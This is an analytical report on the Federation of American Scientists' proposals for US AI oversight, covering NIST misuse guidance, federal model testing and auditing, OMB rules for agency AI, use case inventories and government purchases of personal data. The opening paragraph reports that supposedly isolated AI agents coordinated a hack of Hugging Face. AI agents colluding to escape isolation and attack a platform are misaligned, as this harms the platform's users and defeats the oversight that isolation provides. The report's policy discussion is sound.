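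In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted NIST's focus on malicious users but called for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. FAS had included autonomous models in its RFI response, but its comment on the NIST draft mostly kept to misuse. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MIRI's request looks better after that hack, because guidance about malicious users would not have been enough to prevent it.

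AISI released its second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked EO 14110. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) put much more emphasis on marginal risk, as FAS had wanted. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed more guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain and more detail on timelines across a model's life, which is relevant to FAS's request for testing throughout development. The Center also recognised some of its own earlier suggestions in the draft, so FAS was not the only group whose comments matched the changes.

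### Three proposals for finding problems

A developer's own tests will miss some dangers, and the developer may not disclose others. In 2024 FAS published three proposals to Congress that addressed these problems, and it adapted them for the Trump administration in its 2025 response on the AI Action Plan.

- **A safe harbour for outside researchers.** More than 350 researchers had signed an open letter saying that AI companies gave independent safety researchers no legal protection. FAS wanted the law to protect people who test models in good faith. In 2025 it suggested that the Justice Department clarify that such testing does not violate anti-hacking law, and that federal contracts for generative AI include similar protection.
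- **An incident reporting hub.** Companies and others would voluntarily and confidentially report accidents and security incidents to a body such as NIST, which would look for patterns. FAS's models included reporting systems at the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration.
- **An early-warning system.** Developers would confidentially tell a government clearinghouse when a model showed a dangerous new ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or copying itself without human help. Agencies would then form working groups to prepare defences, ideally before release.

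The safe harbour would cost the least of the three, since it would mostly remove the threat of prosecution, but it would not give researchers access to unreleased models. The hub and the early-warning system would produce information that outsiders cannot get, but they would depend on companies choosing to report. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, though a developer with something embarrassing to hide might still stay silent, and it leaves the public knowing less.

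### Company frameworks and federal testing in 2026

Preparedness frameworks have become normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies published them after the Seoul summit, and assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes a shared structure close to the one FAS examined in 2024: thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests of whether a model is approaching them, and stronger safeguards if it is.

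The clearest change is that legislators increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements, so the frameworks are no longer purely private promises. This provides some of the public accountability that FAS wanted. But where the law lets companies set the thresholds, an undemanding framework is still easy to follow.

Federal testing has also grown, mostly through agreements with developers. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements with CAISI, AISI's successor, as CAISI announced new ones with three other developers. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do if someone defeats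 its protections.

The voluntary scheme that Trump created in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 is more secretive than EO 14110, which made reporting compulsory and set a public threshold. Officials from the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". According to IAPS, a think tank, the government gets such a model for 30 days before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

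In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release the framework that implements the order. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

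### FAS's memos of autumn 2026

By then FAS was giving these models much more attention. More than 3,700 people applied for its policy fellowships, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. In October it published a memo on EO 14409 that objected to the NSA both helping to write the tests and deciding which models meet the threshold. Nobody outside the agency is in a good position to catch its mistakes, which could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

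The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes giving the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. They would report whether a model was above the threshold, below it or undetermined, and the NSA director would still decide. The memo estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million, with perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, so that early access goes to organisations that need it to protect critical infrastructure and can keep the model secure, not simply to those with good connections.

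This would make the testers independent of AI companies, but not of the government. The Pentagon sponsors the proposed centres, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated". Although the public would not see their work, the centres could still catch technical errors and leave a record that makes it harder for the director to ignore an unwelcome result.

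A second memo that autumn proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a nonprofit overseen by CAISI. It would accredit auditors, pay them from a common fund of developers' fees, and assign them by lottery or rotation so that a company could not hire a lenient one. The closest model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Credit rating agencies are a cautionary example, because before the 2008 financial crisis the issuers of securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

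The memo says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by evaluators they select, but this overlooks CAISI's evaluations. Its criticism of the private auditing market is stronger, but the new system it proposes would be voluntary. A company confident in its model might accept a randomly chosen auditor, while the companies that most need scrutiny would have the most reason to refuse. The memo therefore proposes making an audit a condition of selling AI to the federal government. This might persuade many large developers to take part, but it wouldn't affect a company that didn't want federal business.

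The clearinghouse would also need about $180 million over three years, on top of roughly $85 million a year for CAISI, which is more than eight times CAISI's current budget. Congress tried something similar in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain products, and to create one unless the commission found a better alternative. The commission did the study but never created the board.

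## What safeguards did FAS want when agencies themselves use AI?

Most of the AI that federal agencies use is more ordinary than the models NIST worried about. Agencies use it to analyze veterans' feedback, speed up benefits claims and match faces. Mistakes can still lead to lost benefits or wrongful arrests, and people can't switch to another provider as they could with a business. EO 14110 required OMB, then headed by Shalanda Young, to draft rules for agencies. OMB published a draft memorandum on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order.

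### OMB's rules

Young's draft memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that every agency appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The officer would both promote AI and manage its risks, an awkward combination. The largest agencies would also need a board of senior officials that met at least quarterly. Agencies would have to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum and an annual inventory of their AI uses.

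The strictest rules covered "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. AI is rights-impacting if it is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services, for example when it helps to decide benefits claims. It is safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, for example by controlling part of a dam.

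Young (2024) issued the final version on 28 March as memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices for both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. An agency had to assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation before using it. Afterwards it had to monitor the system, train the staff who used it and keep a human involved in important decisions. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to look for discrimination and provide the consultation, notice and human review that EO 14110 had called for. People could opt out of the AI where practicable.

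An agency that failed to follow the practices had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. A waiver required a written finding that following a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

FAS does not appear to have commented on the draft (docket OMB-2023-0020) or answered OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) on AI procurement, which came out with the final memorandum. The only OMB items on an FAS page about the office date from March 2025. A filing could still exist, but unless one is found, FAS's views at the time on the waivers and minimum practices remain unknown.

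### What other commenters disputed

In its response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB counted 208 submissions. Some commenters wanted time limits on waivers, or no waivers at all. OMB kept waivers but required chief AI officers to certify each year that existing waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, had asked OMB to remove the exemptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. OMB replied that Biden had excluded national security systems in EO 14110 and planned a separate memorandum on them. The day the final version came out, the Brennan Center (2024) welcomed its "much-needed checks" but pointed out that nobody outside the government would review a decision to opt out of them. This was a weakness because the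 official who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI.

Other commenters asked OMB to ban particular uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused and told agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. This left the decision to the agency that wanted the system. OMB also moved the deadline for the minimum practices from 1 August to 1 December 2024. As a result, the practices were in full force for only about four months before OMB replaced the memorandum.

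### The use case inventory

FAS took its clearest position on the AI use case inventories, which Trump created by executive order in 2020 and OMB expanded under Biden. From 2024, agencies had to report how they used rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, what risks it posed and how they managed those risks.

In *CDT Comments on OMB-2023-0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had asked for a fuller inventory. It would be the central place to find out whether a use counted as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, whether it had a waiver, and what was in its impact assessment. OMB declined requests for stricter inventory rules, citing existing limits on publishing sensitive law enforcement information and other protected material.

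On 6 March 2025, while the new administration was revising M-24-10, FAS led 16 other organisations in a letter to OMB's new director, Russell Vought, and to Kratsios. The letter, *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), asked the administration to keep the inventories "at their current level of detail". The public could use them to monitor the government's AI, agencies could identify successful projects, and vendors could see what agencies needed. FAS repeated the request in its response on the AI Action Plan. It was right to focus on the level of detail, because Congress had required an inventory without requiring it to be particularly informative.

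As evidence, FAS noted that agencies had disclosed more than 1,700 AI uses at the end of 2024, three times as many as a year earlier. Some of the increase probably came from better reporting rather than new systems, but that also supports FAS's case. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) press release added that the Department of Homeland Security alone had reported 158 active uses, classed 29 of them as high-risk, and documented how it was reducing the risks of 24 of those. FAS presented this as a success and didn't mention the other five. It could have emphasized them, since finding such gaps is one of the best reasons to have an inventory.

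A separate coalition letter that month, led by the American Civil Liberties Union, ACLU (2025), defended both the inventories and the minimum practices. FAS's letter did not mention the practices. Its narrower request may have been easier for the new administration to accept, but an inventory can only show that an agency uses facial recognition, without requiring the agency to test the software first.

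### Help with buying AI

FAS also wanted to make the rules easier to follow. Its memo *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*, written for the administration taking office in 2025, proposed a website that would guide officials through buying an AI system. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, would build it.

Agency staff and vendors consulted for the memo said they did not know when in the buying process to assess a system's impact and risks. FAS proposed an American version of a Brazilian website that is laid out like a subway map. A questionnaire directs officials to the right "line", or purchasing method, and each stop explains what to do at that stage. FAS wanted the American version to clarify existing rules and add as few new ones as possible. It reported that Brazil's federal auditors had praised the site, but gave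 no evidence that purchases had become faster or safer.

In its 2025 response on the AI Action Plan, FAS also proposed a federal centre to help state and local governments buy and use AI, and a pilot programme to place AI specialists in the health department.

### Buying data about people

Agencies also buy commercially available information (CAI), which is data about people or groups that anyone can buy or license. In October 2024, OMB (2024) asked how agencies should handle CAI that contains personally identifiable information (PII). FAS replied on 16 December with *FAS Comments on CAI Handling of PII* (2024), its most detailed statement on AI inside government.

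In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But brokers sell similar data collected through apps, and FAS noted that immigration and border agencies had used it to track people without warrants. AI increases the privacy risk because it can find patterns that identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

To support this point, FAS said that gender, birth date and ZIP code are enough to identify 63% of Americans uniquely, and that 15 characteristics could re-identify 99.98%. It attributed both figures to a 2017 report by the "Georgetown Law Review", but its link leads to the Georgetown Law Technology Review, and neither figure originated there. The first comes from Philippe Golle's 2006 paper *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, which used census data. The second comes from a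 2019 paper in *Nature Communications* by Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, so a 2017 article could not have reported it. The 99.98% figure is an estimate from a statistical model, not a count of people actually re-identified.

Neither figure is about location data, but de Montjoye and other colleagues had published more relevant evidence in 2013. They found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of 1.5 million phone users. Singling out a record doesn't identify its owner, but knowing where a phone is at night often makes the owner easy to identify.

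### One purchase under FAS's three proposals

Suppose an immigration agency wants to buy a broker's file of phone locations and use AI to predict where particular people will be.

Under FAS's first proposal, FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, would also authorise data brokers before an agency signed a contract with them. A broker would have to explain where its location data came from, who owned it, whether phone users had agreed to its sale to the government, how users could opt out or have their data deleted, and how the broker protected it. The broker would also have to list the datasets it had combined and describe how it had anonymised them. FAS based much of this list on Ag Data Transparent, a voluntary certificate for companies that handle farmers' data. The certificate's administrator checks that a company's answers match its contracts.

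This would expose a broker that lied, but it might not stop one that disclosed bad practices. FAS asked for a description of "whether or not" people had consented, but did not say that a broker without consent must be refused authorisation. If FedRAMP checked only that the paperwork was accurate, a broker could admit that nobody had agreed to the sale and still be authorised.

OMB had also rejected a similar use of FedRAMP nine months earlier, after some commenters on the draft memorandum asked for the programme to check compliance with the AI risk practices. OMB replied that those risks depend on context, since software that summarises news articles needs different tests when it summarises veterans' applications for benefits. FAS did not address this objection. It has less force against vetting brokers, because a broker's security and sources are the same whoever the customer is. But it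 does apply to how the agency will use the data, which is the most important question about the purchase, since one agency could use a file to plan roads and another could use the same file to find people to deport.

A 2002 law requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment when they start a new electronic collection of identifiable information about ten or more people. FAS's second proposal was for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies review these assessments at least every three years and include the source of any commercially available information (CAI), the vendor's name, and the contract and licensing terms. Journalists could then learn that the immigration agency was buying phone location data, and from whom. Intelligence agencies already had to record the sources and licensing terms of sensitive CAI under a May 2024 framework.

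Agencies were already supposed to update their assessments when privacy risks changed, including when they added commercial data to an existing system. FAS cited a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) that many agencies did not publish or update them on time. A fixed renewal date would at least make late updates easy to spot. But FAS was wrong to say that Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a new assessment every three years. The article sets no interval and calls for a review when the risk changes, much like the American rule that FAS wanted to tighten. A renewal requirement also wouldn't help when an agency had never written an assessment. In 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general found that immigration, border and Secret Service officials had bought phone location data without the required approved assessments.

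The third proposal was to help agencies use privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while exposing less about individuals. OMB would find out which agencies already used them and what stopped others. Experts from a proposed "Responsible Data Sharing Core", run by the US Digital Service, would then advise agencies on which tools to use.

FAS's main example was differential privacy, which the Census Bureau uses. The idea is to add random noise to a result so that it reveals very little about whether any one person is in the data. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

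P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Suppose an agency wants to know how many phones crossed a bridge on Monday, and the true answer is 1,204. One person can change the count by at most one. If ε is 0.5, a standard method adds noise that averages two phones in either direction, so the agency might see 1,202 or 1,207. No result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with a particular person in the data as without them. An error of two hardly matters here, but it would make a count of three useless. The protection weakens as the agency asks more questions. After ten such queries, the total ε could reach 5, which would raise the limit on that ratio from about 1.65 to about 148.

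Differential privacy would work well for a transport department studying traffic, but it would be useless to the immigration agency in the example, which wants to find particular people. The agency would have no reason to use it unless required to, so the third proposal would do the least for people the government is looking for.

### Accountability and its cost

The Brennan Center, EPIC and 14 other groups sent OMB a joint comment on the same day as FAS, urging it to prohibit agencies from getting around constitutional and statutory privacy protections (Brennan Center, *Comment Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget Regarding Executive Branch*, 2025). FAS raised the same constitutional concerns, but its proposals would mostly make purchases better documented. It noted that a bill to restrict some sales of data to the government had passed the House and stalled in the Senate, and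 it presented its proposals as steps OMB could take without a new law.

FAS did not estimate how much staff, money or time its proposals would require. Vetting brokers would probably require the most. FedRAMP would need people who understood data markets as well as cloud security, and slow reviews could delay harmless purchases, such as health records for medical research. The burden per purchase would fall if many agencies bought from the same broker, but small brokers might not bother to apply. FAS warned in its procurement memo that existing rules could overwhelm public servants, and a vetting requirement would add to those rules.

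Naming the vendor in a privacy assessment would take much less work, since the agency already has the contract. It would also give outsiders something specific to investigate, so it offers the most benefit for the effort of any of FAS's ideas. The three-year review is harder to judge. It would be worthwhile for a system that tracks people, but for a routine mailing list, an agency could easily just change the date. OMB could have limited the full review to sensitive data and allowed a short confirmation for everything else.

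### What replaced M-24-10

In April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single "high-impact" category and gave agencies a year to apply a shorter list of minimum practices. It kept testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals, but dropped the specific duties to look for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and let them opt out. It also kept chief AI officers, compliance plans and the annual inventory.

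FAS thus got at least part of what it asked for. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list AI that they are developing, testing or using, or have retired since the previous inventory. This includes AI built into other software and AI that a contractor developed. The listing rules are broad, but FAS had also cared about how much agencies disclose about each use.

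FAS's privacy proposals have made less progress. Trump revoked EO 14110 five weeks after FAS sent its comment, which removed the presidential instruction behind OMB's questions, and no OMB guidance on CAI appears to have followed. On the same day, he turned the US Digital Service, which FAS had wanted to run its team of privacy experts, into the Department of Government Efficiency. In its 2025 response on the AI Action Plan, FAS again proposed FedRAMP authorisation for data brokers, with more emphasis on national security. It also asked for an inventory of privacy-enhancing technologies, but dropped the three-year review and the naming of vendors. FedRAMP has since prioritised speed, and its "20x" initiative, according to GSA, expedites the approval of generative AI platforms for government use.
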